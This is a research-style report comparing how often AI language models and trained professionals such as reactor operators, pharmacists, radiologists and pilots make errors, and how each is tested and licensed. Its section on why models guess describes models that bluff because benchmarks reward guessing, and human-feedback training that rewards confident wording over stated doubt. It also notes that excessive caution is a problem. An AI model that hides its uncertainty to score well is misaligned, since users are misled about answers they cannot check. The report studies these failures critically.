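A model's own text becomes part of its input, so a wrong intermediate result can mislead every later step. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had GPT-4o check 50 solutions by the five open models step by step, and found that between 17% and 20% of the faulty premises came from an earlier wrong conclusion. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time. Taking more steps did not guarantee that a model would recover from an error. The open Qwen model's wrong solutions averaged 51 steps, with one reaching 179, while Llama's averaged five.

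Writing out the steps can also prevent errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter, which can make the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out, checked each letter and correctly counted one D.

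Reasoning models also did better on the altered puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o got wrong and failed only three that GPT-4o got right. The advantage was smaller for Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 puzzles that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed but failed 25 that the older model solved. Because these comparisons are between different models, the gains may have come partly from other improvements. Varying the amount of reasoning within one model is a cleaner test. On the First Exam, more reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon greatly with mathematics but barely with images.

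On written problems, current models seem to gain more from checking their work than they lose by building on their own mistakes. Agents have fewer chances to recover, because they may be unable to reverse a payment or restore a deleted file.

### Why models guess

A "hallucination" is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. During post-training, developers turn it into a useful assistant and could in principle teach it to say "I don't know".

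The argument about pretraining starts from a simpler task, which is to sort plausible statements into true and false. Any language model can do this sorting after a fashion, if one counts as true the statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold. A model that rarely produced false statements would therefore also be a good sorter. It follows that where good sorting is impossible, the model must produce errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

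$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is its error rate when sorting true statements from false ones in an even mixture. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small.

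Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to sort correct spellings from incorrect ones, and it seldom misspells. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model can do no better than chance at sorting true dates from false ones, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is close to one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the formula gives a share of false answers close to 100%.

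The same approach estimates the error rate for a whole class of facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that many facts seen only once suggest many others not seen at all. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models, as expected, invented more about concepts that were rarer in their training text. It singles out medicine and law, where rare terms come up often and users often lack the expertise to spot an invention.

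Still, hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little reason to train models to say "I don't know", because most tests score that reply as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one model answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets six right. If correct answers earn one point and wrong answers aren't penalized, the guessing model scores higher, 76 to 70. It scores lower if each wrong answer loses more than a quarter of a point.

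| Points lost per wrong answer | Worth answering if more than | Cautious model's score | Bluffing model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 70 | 76 |
| 1 | 50% sure | 70 | 52 |
| 3 | 75% sure | 70 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% sure | 70 | −140 |

Nine of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. They propose that test questions should state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

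$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. (Their paper prints a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.) If a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should recommend a dose only when it is more than 99% sure.

Exams for people often reward bluffing too. Kalai and colleagues suggest that people learn its drawbacks outside school, whereas language models are always being tested. Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and, in earlier years, the American SAT, deduct points for wrong answers.

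There is some direct evidence that rewards matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training in which models earned a moderate reward for saying "I don't know". These models gave significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, and larger models managed this trade-off best. Too much caution is also a problem, as the painkiller test in the first section showed.

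It is less clear that public benchmarks keep models guessing. Developers choose their own training rewards, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models. OpenAI, which employs three of the four researchers behind the argument, achieved this while most popular benchmarks still rewarded guessing. Better grading would probably help, but models can evidently improve without it. These incentives also don't explain why a model miscounts mugs in a picture, which is an error of perception.

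### Why a guess reads like knowledge

A person who is unsure may pause, hedge or cross something out. A model does this only if it learns to, and it learns mostly from finished prose, with the hesitation edited out. Tone and sentence structure, like spelling, follow patterns that recur in millions of documents, so a model can reproduce them even when it lacks the fact the sentence is supposed to convey. For example, it can write a fluent sentence about someone's birthday that is correct except for the date.

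Training on human feedback can make this worse. In a common form of post-training, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the reward favours confidence as well as correctness. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

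A model's token probabilities can show uncertainty that its prose does not. *I-CALM* (2026) cites studies which found that the confidence models state in words sometimes matches the probabilities they assign to tokens and sometimes diverges from them. Most chatbot users see only the words. Newer models sometimes express doubt, but most of their wrong answers on the First Exam came without a warning.

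### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A memorised solution tends to produce the same wrong answer every time, while sampling scatters a model's answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much each pattern contributes to total error, using a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of total error "error-incoherence".

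Suppose a model picks the right answer to a question in a share $p$ of runs and the same wrong answer in the rest. If each run is scored 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, the squared bias is $2(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $2p(1-p)$. They add up to a total error of $2(1-p)$, so variance makes up a share $p$ of the total. The patterned worker's errors are all bias. The random worker, who is right 90% of the time on every question, has a variance share of 90%.

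The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and ran each set three times, so the measured variation reflects changes in the prompt as well as chance.

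Variance made up a larger share of error on questions that took more reasoning. Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs of the same question that used more reasoning than the median with runs that used less. Variance made up a substantially larger share of error in the longer runs, although accuracy was similar in both groups. The pattern also held for software repairs, where they measured the number of actions instead of the length of reasoning.

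This comparison rules out question difficulty as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes scattered answers. A model may write more on runs where its answer was already unsettled. Raising the models' reasoning budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4, so an operator probably wouldn't get more consistent answers by cutting reasoning short.

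As Qwen3 models grew, variance made up a smaller share of their errors on easy general-knowledge questions, but the same or a larger share on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy, but take it as a sign that greater scale alone is unlikely to remove incoherent errors.

The example with $p$ suggests a less worrying interpretation. If a small model always gives the same wrong answer to a hard question and a larger one gets it right half the time, the variance share rises from zero to 50%, even though the larger model is better. The error due to variance can also fall while its share of the total grows. If total error falls from 40 to 10 and the variance share doubles from 30% to 60%, the error due to variance falls from 12 to 6. An employer who wants to know how often a model will fail needs the total error as well as the variance share.

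Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced bias (consistent error) faster than variance (scattered error), so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. They suggest that small deviations add up unless something corrects them, though they did not test whether this caused the results in commercial models. Averaging several answers is one correction. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, but bias did not change.

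From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the tasks tested, which were exam questions and software repairs with clear right answers. They also warn that bias could dominate if developers train a model towards the wrong objective.

Later results only partly fit this pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra's few errors on the First Exam's short questions were mostly consistent, as the trend on easy questions suggests. But when METR ran agent tasks repeatedly, as described in the first section, runs of the same task also tended to succeed or fail together.

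### Uneven quality that users cannot see

Users could work around these errors if they knew where to expect them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses what happens when they don't. "Jagged" describes a mixture of excellent and poor performance on tasks that look alike. Gans compares a model to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks the model can do correctly. Between pylons, the model has to extrapolate from what it has learned, and it performs worse as the span gets longer.

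Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, and an engineer considers an average span under 6 metres safe. The average is 5 metres, so the engineer might approve the bridge. But someone crossing it spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is $0.2\times2+0.8\times8=6.8$ metres, which is over the limit. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

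In the full model, tasks lie along a line and the pylons fall on it at random, with an average of $\lambda$ per unit of length. For a task at point $x$ between pylons at $a$ and $b$, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}.$$

The expected error is zero at each pylon and greatest halfway between them, and it averages one sixth of the length of the gap. The average gap is $1/\lambda$, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that averages $2/\lambda$, because long gaps contain more tasks. The expected error on a random task is therefore $1/(3\lambda)$. A user who can't see the gaps should rely on the model only if this error is small enough for the model to be worth using. If a job allows only a tenth as much error, the model needs ten times as many pylons.

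Doubling the number of pylons on the bridge would cut the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, and the average span underfoot to 3.4 metres. The bridge would now meet the 6-metre limit, but people crossing it would still walk 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Gans offers this as a reason surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve. By the same reasoning, enough improvement can make a model safe to use blindly, if the job's tolerance for error stays the same.

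Gans's model is theoretical and includes no new measurements of AI systems. The warning about averages applies to tests that give short and long spans equal weight. A test that sampled tasks in proportion to their real use would not have this bias. The First Exam is biased in the opposite direction because it kept only questions that some model had failed. The assumption that users can't see the gaps has better support from the First Exam and Princeton's tracker, described in the previous section.

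If users could tell in advance which tasks a model would do reliably, they could give it those and do the rest themselves. Even a model that is unsafe on average would then be useful for some tasks. The model's internal activity might provide such a signal. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained simple statistical predictors on the internal activity of 60 open models. For competition mathematics, the predictors' ranking of problems by difficulty had a correlation of up to 0.88 with a ranking based on human results. For school mathematics problems ranked by how often language models solved them, the best correlation was 0.58. The two sets contained different problems, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, it suggests that models' internal activity tracks what people find hard better than what models find hard, and users would need the latter to predict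 a model's errors.

Without such a signal, users have to learn from experience where a model fails. Gans shows that this is slow when tasks vary in many ways, even for a sophisticated user. It may be even slower with better models, because they give users fewer failures to learn from. Someone who checks 100 answers will find about 20 failures if the model errs 20% of the time, but only about one if it errs 1% of the time.

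## How often do skilled people err in critical jobs?

Error estimates for trained reactor operators in an emergency mostly fall between one in ten attempts and one in 10,000. Observers have found pharmacists making a mistake on about one prescription in 60, and radiologists misreading about three in ten abnormal scans. These rates differ partly because some jobs are harder, and partly because researchers count errors against different denominators.

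### Putting a number on operator error

In the early 1960s Alan Swain and colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, developed a way to predict errors in assembling nuclear weapons, which became known as THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). An analyst splits a job into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, gives each step a human error probability and combines the results. WASH-1400, the US government's 1975 study of reactor accidents, applied the idea to power plants, and Swain and Guttmann (1980) expanded it in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The handbook's final edition put the chance of misreading a dial at 3 in 1,000 and a digital display at 1 in 1,000, with the caveat that either figure could be three times too high or too low. Swain and Guttmann thought such numbers good enough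 to compare procedures or equipment within a plant, and "for gross comparisons among plants", which is a more modest purpose than setting a human benchmark for machines.

THERP is laborious, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also uses a shorter method called SPAR-H. It divides a task into diagnosis, which covers all the thinking, and action, which means carrying out the decision. The method's 2005 manual sets the nominal error probability at 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The action figure comes from error rates for simple operations such as pressing a button (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011, *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*). The analyst then multiplies these probabilities by factors for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, training, written procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty, and how the plant organises work.

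Suppose several pieces of equipment fail at once in a reactor, their symptoms overlap, and the crew fears a release of radioactive material. The crew has just enough time to work out what is wrong. Whaley and colleagues advise setting aside enough time for the action first and leaving the rest for diagnosis, so only diagnosis is treated as short of time. If the action is simple, the manual's multipliers give the following.

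| | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal error probability | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Extreme stress | × 5 | × 5 |
| High complexity | × 5 | × 1 |
| Barely adequate time | × 10 | × 1 |
| Product | 2.5 | 0.005 |
| After correction | 0.716 | 0.005 |

A probability of 2.5 is impossible, so SPAR-H replaces the product with

$$P=\frac{p\,m}{p\,(m-1)+1},$$

where $p$ is the nominal probability and $m$ is the combined multiplier, here 250. The formula multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. Odds of 1 to 99 become 250 to 99, which is a probability of 250/349, or 0.716. The chance of failing at diagnosis, action or both is then $0.716+0.005-0.716\times0.005$, or about 0.72.

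Whaley and colleagues call for the correction only when the product would exceed 1, which can make more stress appear to improve the crew's chances. If stress in the example were high instead of extreme, its multiplier would be 2 and the product would be exactly 1, which taken literally means the crew is certain to fail. The 2005 manual avoids this by applying the correction whenever three or more conditions are adverse, which gives 0.50 for diagnosis under high stress and 0.72 under extreme stress.

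The estimate also depends heavily on the analyst's judgment. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one problem twice, for instance by penalising a crew for lack of time and again for the stress it causes. If an analyst decided that lack of time explained all the stress in the example, the multiplier for diagnosis would fall from 250 to 50 and the error probability would fall to 0.50.

Whaley and colleagues suggest never putting a single human error probability below 1 in 100,000, because very small estimates leave out unlikely events that would matter more than the error being analysed. For example, they cite a heart-attack death rate of about one in a million per hour for men in their forties, so an analyst who claims that an operator will err only once in a million attempts also has to consider the chance that the operator will die during the shift. They think rates that low are credible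 only for highly repetitive, highly skilled work such as taking weapons apart.

### What operators do in practice

SPAR-H's multipliers rest on less evidence than their precision suggests. In the draft *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, NRC staff members Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra count about fifty methods for estimating human error and say that a shortage of suitable data has limited them all. They acknowledge that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the regulator's decisions. To address this, they collected error rates from plant records, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgment, and sorted them by the kind of mental work that failed and the conditions at the time.

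The collection gives analysts a way to derive a multiplier from data. They divide the error rate under a bad condition by the rate without it, which gives the condition's weight, $w$. The accompanying method then combines most conditions by adding their effects:

$$P=P_{\text{base}}\,\bigl[1+(w_1-1)+(w_2-1)+\cdots\bigr].$$

Two conditions that each make errors five times as likely raise the estimate ninefold under this formula. Multiplying the two factors, as SPAR-H would, raises it 25-fold. With three such conditions, the increases are 13-fold and 125-fold. The choice of formula can therefore change the estimate for a crew in serious trouble about tenfold, even when analysts agree on every observation.

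Nobody had independently checked the draft's data points, and Xing and colleagues advised practitioners not to use them without checking them first. In January 2025, the NRC released a final version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, and in July it released a check of the data, *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA*.

Simulators supply some of the best evidence, because researchers can give the same emergency to many crews. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2022) used American and South Korean simulator records to estimate error probabilities in *SACADA and HuREX part 2*. But such records provide little information about rare errors. By April 2015, the American database held 7,042 usable observations of crews. Even if all of them had been of the same task, an error that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would have had an even chance of never appearing.

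Errors in difficult emergencies are much easier to observe. In a study of human reliability methods at the Halden research centre in Norway, 14 licensed crews had to find and isolate a leaking steam generator. One crew missed the time limit in the standard version of the accident. Seven missed it in a second version, where a broken steam pipe and missing radiation readings disguised the leak. Those crews were late, which is a milder failure than never finding the fault. With only 14 crews, the true failure rate in the second version could be from about 23% to 77%.

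The same study tested how crews respond to a misleading instrument. A relief valve stuck partly open, and the crews had five minutes to order a backup valve shut. All seven crews whose indicator correctly showed the relief valve open gave the order in time, but none of the seven whose indicator showed it closed did. Trained people can therefore resemble the patterned worker described in the first section.

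### Errors in medicine, and what they are counted against

Flynn, Barker and Carnahan sent observers to 50 American pharmacies for a study published in 2003. They found errors in 77 of 4,481 prescriptions (1.7%) and judged five of the errors clinically important, or about one per 900 prescriptions. Errors were far more common when nurses gave patients their medicine. In 2002, Barker, Flynn and colleagues reported on 36 American hospitals and nursing homes, where observers watched nurses give drugs and compared each dose with the doctor's order. They found errors in 605 of 3,216 doses (19%).

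The second rate is less alarming when the errors are broken down. In 43% of the erroneous doses, the only fault was that the patient got the drug at the wrong time. Without those, the error rate would be about 11%. The researchers thought that 7% of the errors could have harmed someone, which is a little over 1% of all doses. A hospital could honestly report any of these three rates as its nurses' error rate, but a company selling a dispensing robot would prefer the highest because it would make the robot look better by comparison.

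Radiology has an even larger gap between two valid error rates. Brady's 2017 review of error in the field put the everyday rate at 3% to 5% of reports, but also described studies, going back to the 1940s, in which radiologists got about 30% of abnormal images wrong. Both rates can be right because most images are normal and therefore hard to get wrong. If 12 scans in 100 are abnormal and a radiologist misses 30% of those but makes no other mistakes, the error rate is 3.6% across all scans but 30% for patients with an abnormality such as a tumour.

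Singh, Meyer and Thomas estimated in 2014 that about 5% of American adults experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. This is a yearly rate per person, so the risk at each appointment is lower. For emergency departments, a 2022 review by Newman-Toker and colleagues for the US government estimated that 5.7% of visits involve a misdiagnosis and 0.3% lead to serious harm from the error. Emergency physicians' organisations objected strongly. Their objection had some merit, because the overall rates came from three fairly small studies in Canada, Spain and Switzerland. Reviewers also usually know how a case turned out, which can make a missed diagnosis look more obvious than it was at the time.

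### The same case, judged twice

Humanity's First Exam did not test whether people give the same answer twice. Studies of professionals have tested this, and many professionals do poorly.

In 2010, Abujudeh and colleagues had three experienced radiologists at an American teaching hospital reread abdominal CT scans without seeing the original reports. The new readings differed in a major way from a colleague's original report in 26% of cases, and from the radiologist's own in 32%. With so few readers, the difference between the two rates means little, but the radiologists evidently disagreed with their own earlier readings about as often as with their colleagues'.

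Fingerprint examiners, whose mistakes can send an innocent person to prison, were more consistent. In a 2012 study, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues had 72 examiners each re-judge 25 pairs of prints they had first judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90% of their decisions that the prints came from different people. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive", which is less serious than a reversal. None of the examiners who had wrongly declared a match repeated the mistake when they saw the pair again, so these errors were random and a second look would have exposed them.

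Disagreement between professionals can be even larger. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise* describes several "noise audits", in which an organisation has many of its staff judge the same cases separately. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two prices. For claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, it was 43%.

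The book also reports a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The judges agreed unanimously in only three cases on whether to impose prison. The average prison term was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges would differ by 3.8 years on average. The judges read short summaries, and a full trial might have reduced or increased their disagreement.

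The two audits show that a client's premium or a defendant's prison sentence depended partly on who happened to get the file. They don't give an error rate, because premiums and sentences have no agreed right answer. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide error into squared bias and squared noise, the same formula Hägele and colleagues applied to language models, and by that measure inconsistent answers are as much a problem for people as for machines.

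Inconsistency is harder to detect in people than in AI models. A company can give a model the same case a hundred times in an afternoon, but a doctor who saw the same patient's file twice in a day would remember it. Researchers therefore have to wait months or disguise the case, and most employers never test for inconsistency at all.

Human reliability analysts also differ in their estimates of how often people err. In a European exercise in the 1980s, teams that analysed the same nuclear plant tasks produced error probabilities that differed by a factor of ten or more, even when they used the same method.

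### Fatigue, stress and unfamiliar situations

In a 2004 study, Landrigan and colleagues followed junior doctors in intensive care units at a Boston hospital. The doctors made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, and 100 on a schedule without those shifts. In another study that year, Rogers and colleagues had 393 American hospital nurses keep logbooks. The odds of an error were about three times as high on shifts of 12.5 hours or more as on shifts of up to 8.5 hours.

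Shorter shifts don't always reduce errors. Landrigan and colleagues repeated the experiment in six children's intensive care units, in a trial published in 2020. Doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter shifts, compared with 79 on the long ones. The shorter shifts had left each doctor with more patients, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for that. A hospital that shortens shifts to reduce fatigue can therefore easily overload its doctors.

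People can also tire of a task long before a shift ends. Whaley and colleagues say that performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring. This is a problem for any plan that relies on a person to watch a machine that is nearly always right.

The evidence on stress is older and more limited. Whaley and colleagues say that a little stress helps people concentrate, and they raise their error estimates for stress only when a situation is outside what a crew has experienced or trained for. WASH-1400 assumed that operators would get a given action wrong 90% of the time five minutes after a major loss of reactor coolant, 10% of the time after half an hour, and 1% after several hours. Those figures were based largely on judgment. Swain and Guttmann's chapter on stress has a section called "The Data Problem", and they derived their estimate for extreme stress partly from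 old military research, including experiments that ethics committees would probably not allow today, in which soldiers believed that a staged emergency was real.

The Halden results are better evidence for unfamiliar situations, since the failure rate rose from one crew in 14 to seven in 14 when the accident no longer resembled the one in the training manual. Language models have a comparable weakness with altered versions of famous puzzles. However, a supervisor could have recognised signs of the operators' trouble, such as symptoms that didn't fit together, whereas an altered puzzle can look ordinary.

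### Do people know when they are about to err?

Some conditions that make people unreliable can be identified in advance. A hospital knows who has been awake for 20 hours, and a plant manager knows which operators have never practised responding to a particular accident. People also have some sense of which cases are hard. In the fingerprint study, examiners were less likely to reach the same decision again on comparisons they had rated difficult, so a laboratory could use those ratings to choose which cases to check.

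Doctors' confidence is a weak signal of whether their diagnoses are right. In a 2013 study, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians got 55% of the easier diagnoses right but only 6% of the harder ones, while their average confidence fell only from 7.2 out of 10 to 6.4. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the physicians couldn't examine a patient or ask a colleague. Even so, someone relying on the physicians' confidence would have had very little warning that their diagnoses of the harder cases were usually wrong.

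People do catch many of their own mistakes. The nurses in the 2004 logbook study recorded 199 errors and 213 near errors, which were mistakes they noticed in time. The true share that nurses catch is probably less than half, because they can't record errors that nobody noticed. People are also more likely to catch a mistake when there is time left to notice it. A 1995 study of drug errors at two Boston hospitals by Bates and colleagues found that staff intercepted 48% of errors that began when a doctor ordered the drug, but none of those that began when someone gave it to the patient.

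People are worst at correcting their own errors when they have misunderstood the situation, because each new reading then seems to fit the mistaken explanation. Whaley and colleagues call this a mindset and treat it as the main reason one operator error leads to another. Extra time does not necessarily help. They note that operators in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had many hours and still made mistakes. New information can break the mindset, and so can a newcomer who doesn't simply trust the person already in charge. An AI agent that builds on its own early mistake fails in a similar way.

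Lapses in routine work are the clearest examples of human error that goes unnoticed. In August 1987 the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 255 took off from Detroit without extending the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. Setting them is part of every takeoff, and both pilots were experienced. Investigators concluded that the pilots had not gone through the taxi checklist, which would have reminded them. An alarm should have warned them, but it had no electrical power. The aircraft crashed seconds after leaving the ground, killing 156 people.

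## What must people prove to hold a critical job, and would the same checks work for a model?

The licensing rules for American airline pilots and reactor operators, and for British doctors, require supervised experience, then tests or reviews for as long as the person does the job. They set no maximum error rate. An employer would learn less from applying the same checks to a language model, because the checks depend on facts about people that don't all hold for models. However, a model can take far more tests than any person.

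### Pilots, reactor operators and doctors

A pilot needs 1,000 hours of relevant flying, for example as an airline co-pilot, before commanding an airliner in the United States. Under the federal rules reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, a captain must then pass a proficiency check every 12 months and, halfway between checks, pass another or complete an approved simulator course. Once a year the captain also flies an ordinary route while a check pilot watches. Every airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, in the aircraft or a simulator. A pilot who fails a manoeuvre can get extra training on the spot and try again, but one who fails again can't fly for the airline until passing a full check.

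Captains also need a medical certificate, which lasts a year, or six months from the age of 40, according to *Medical certificates* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. The eCFR's *Cumulative limitations* restricts pilots to 100 hours of flying in any 28 days, 1,000 hours of flying in any year and 60 hours on duty in any seven days, however alert they feel.

Applicants for a US reactor operator's licence take a written examination and an operating test. The written questions are a representative sample from 14 subject areas, based partly on an analysis of the job, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule. According to CustomsMobile, applicants who fail can reapply after two months, with a statement from the employer describing their extra training, and must wait six months after a second failure.

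Under eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, a reactor operator's licence lasts six years and is valid at only one plant. Operators must work at least five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. They have a medical examination every two years and undergo drug and alcohol testing. They must also pass an operating test every year. NRC inspection guidance specifies a written examination every two years. Their training includes annual practice in handling a loss of coolant or electrical power, which few will ever face on the job. If they fail, the NRC can keep them off duty until they complete more training.

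Doctors learn much of their job under supervision. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, notes that American doctors seeking board certification must complete a residency, typically as long as medical school, in which they see how treatments affect patients. In Britain, doctors in training have a competence review at least every 12 months, according to Peninsula Deanery, a National Health Service training body.

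Qualified British doctors then go through revalidation. The General Medical Council's *Guidance for doctors* requires an annual appraisal of all their work, including serious incidents, complaints, and feedback from patients and colleagues. About every five years, a senior doctor advises the council on whether the doctor is fit to practise. The council can then renew the licence, postpone the decision or withdraw the licence, according to its *What is revalidation?*. Most doctors take no exam for revalidation, so the process can miss an error that no patient or colleague noticed.

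### Why a short examination works for people

An examination covers a tiny part of what an operator or doctor may face. It can justify a licence only if skill on the tested tasks carries over to related ones and the person stays much the same until the next check. Regulators also assume that people notice when a task is beyond their ability, and that someone can hold them responsible for their mistakes.

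*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why people's skill carries over from a test to other cases. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to expose the mistake. If people misunderstood a concept in only four ways, four questions, each chosen to expose one misunderstanding, would show whether someone understood it. If a model could fail on any of a thousand kinds of case, in any combination, four correct answers would show very little about the other 996.

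To state this formally, let an interpretation $f$ be a rule that marks each possible use of a concept as right or wrong, let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all }x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^* .$$

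The inference is safe for a model only if its misunderstandings also belong to $\mathcal{F}_h$. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this on seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had the definition right, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to write an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also got a little over a quarter of yes-or-no questions about examples wrong. (The published figure for those questions is 55%, on a scale where guessing scores 100%.)

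The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones would probably do better. The researchers also didn't give the same tasks to people. They judged from examples that someone who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, which is plausible but leaves the human failure rate unknown. A better exam would include some application questions as well as definitions, though when Mancoridis and colleagues simulated adding them, success on further questions became only modestly easier to predict.

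On the more recent Humanity's First Exam, the best model's skill usually carried over between similar questions. But when a strong model failed one question in a set of four similar ones, it usually passed the other three, so an examiner who asked only those three would not have known about the failure.

An examination can still work for a model if its questions are a random sample of the job's tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a score on a random sample predicts the score on other questions drawn in the same way. If a hospital tests a model on 1,000 randomly chosen cases of its own, the error rate should be a fair estimate for the next 1,000, provided the mix of patients stays the same. The result is a much weaker guide to the model's errors on kinds of patient who weren't in the sample. A human examination can be short because a few well-chosen questions test understanding, but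 a model has to be tested on enough cases to measure its error rate directly.

### What people infer from a model's answers

Many employers will try a model on a few tasks and then decide what work to give it, much as they would with a new colleague. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how this can make a better model perform worse in use. Suppose two models can do arithmetic, and the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user gives the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, gives it all three kinds of work, and gets wrong answers to the single-variable problems.

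To measure how people generalise, the researchers asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each participant how a model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to tracking the positions of football players. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that seemed likely to change them. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would revise an estimate. It predicted revisions 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

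The researchers used these predictions to score eight models on how well their results matched people's expectations. If people give a model a probability $b$ of being right, and $y$ is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, each question earns

$$yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

and the researchers divide the total by the highest possible total. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much more wrong answers matter than right ones. A weight of 1 suits someone who will use a model when they are at least 50% sure of it, and a weight of 99 suits someone who insists on 99%.

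| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at 50% and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when errors have serious consequences.

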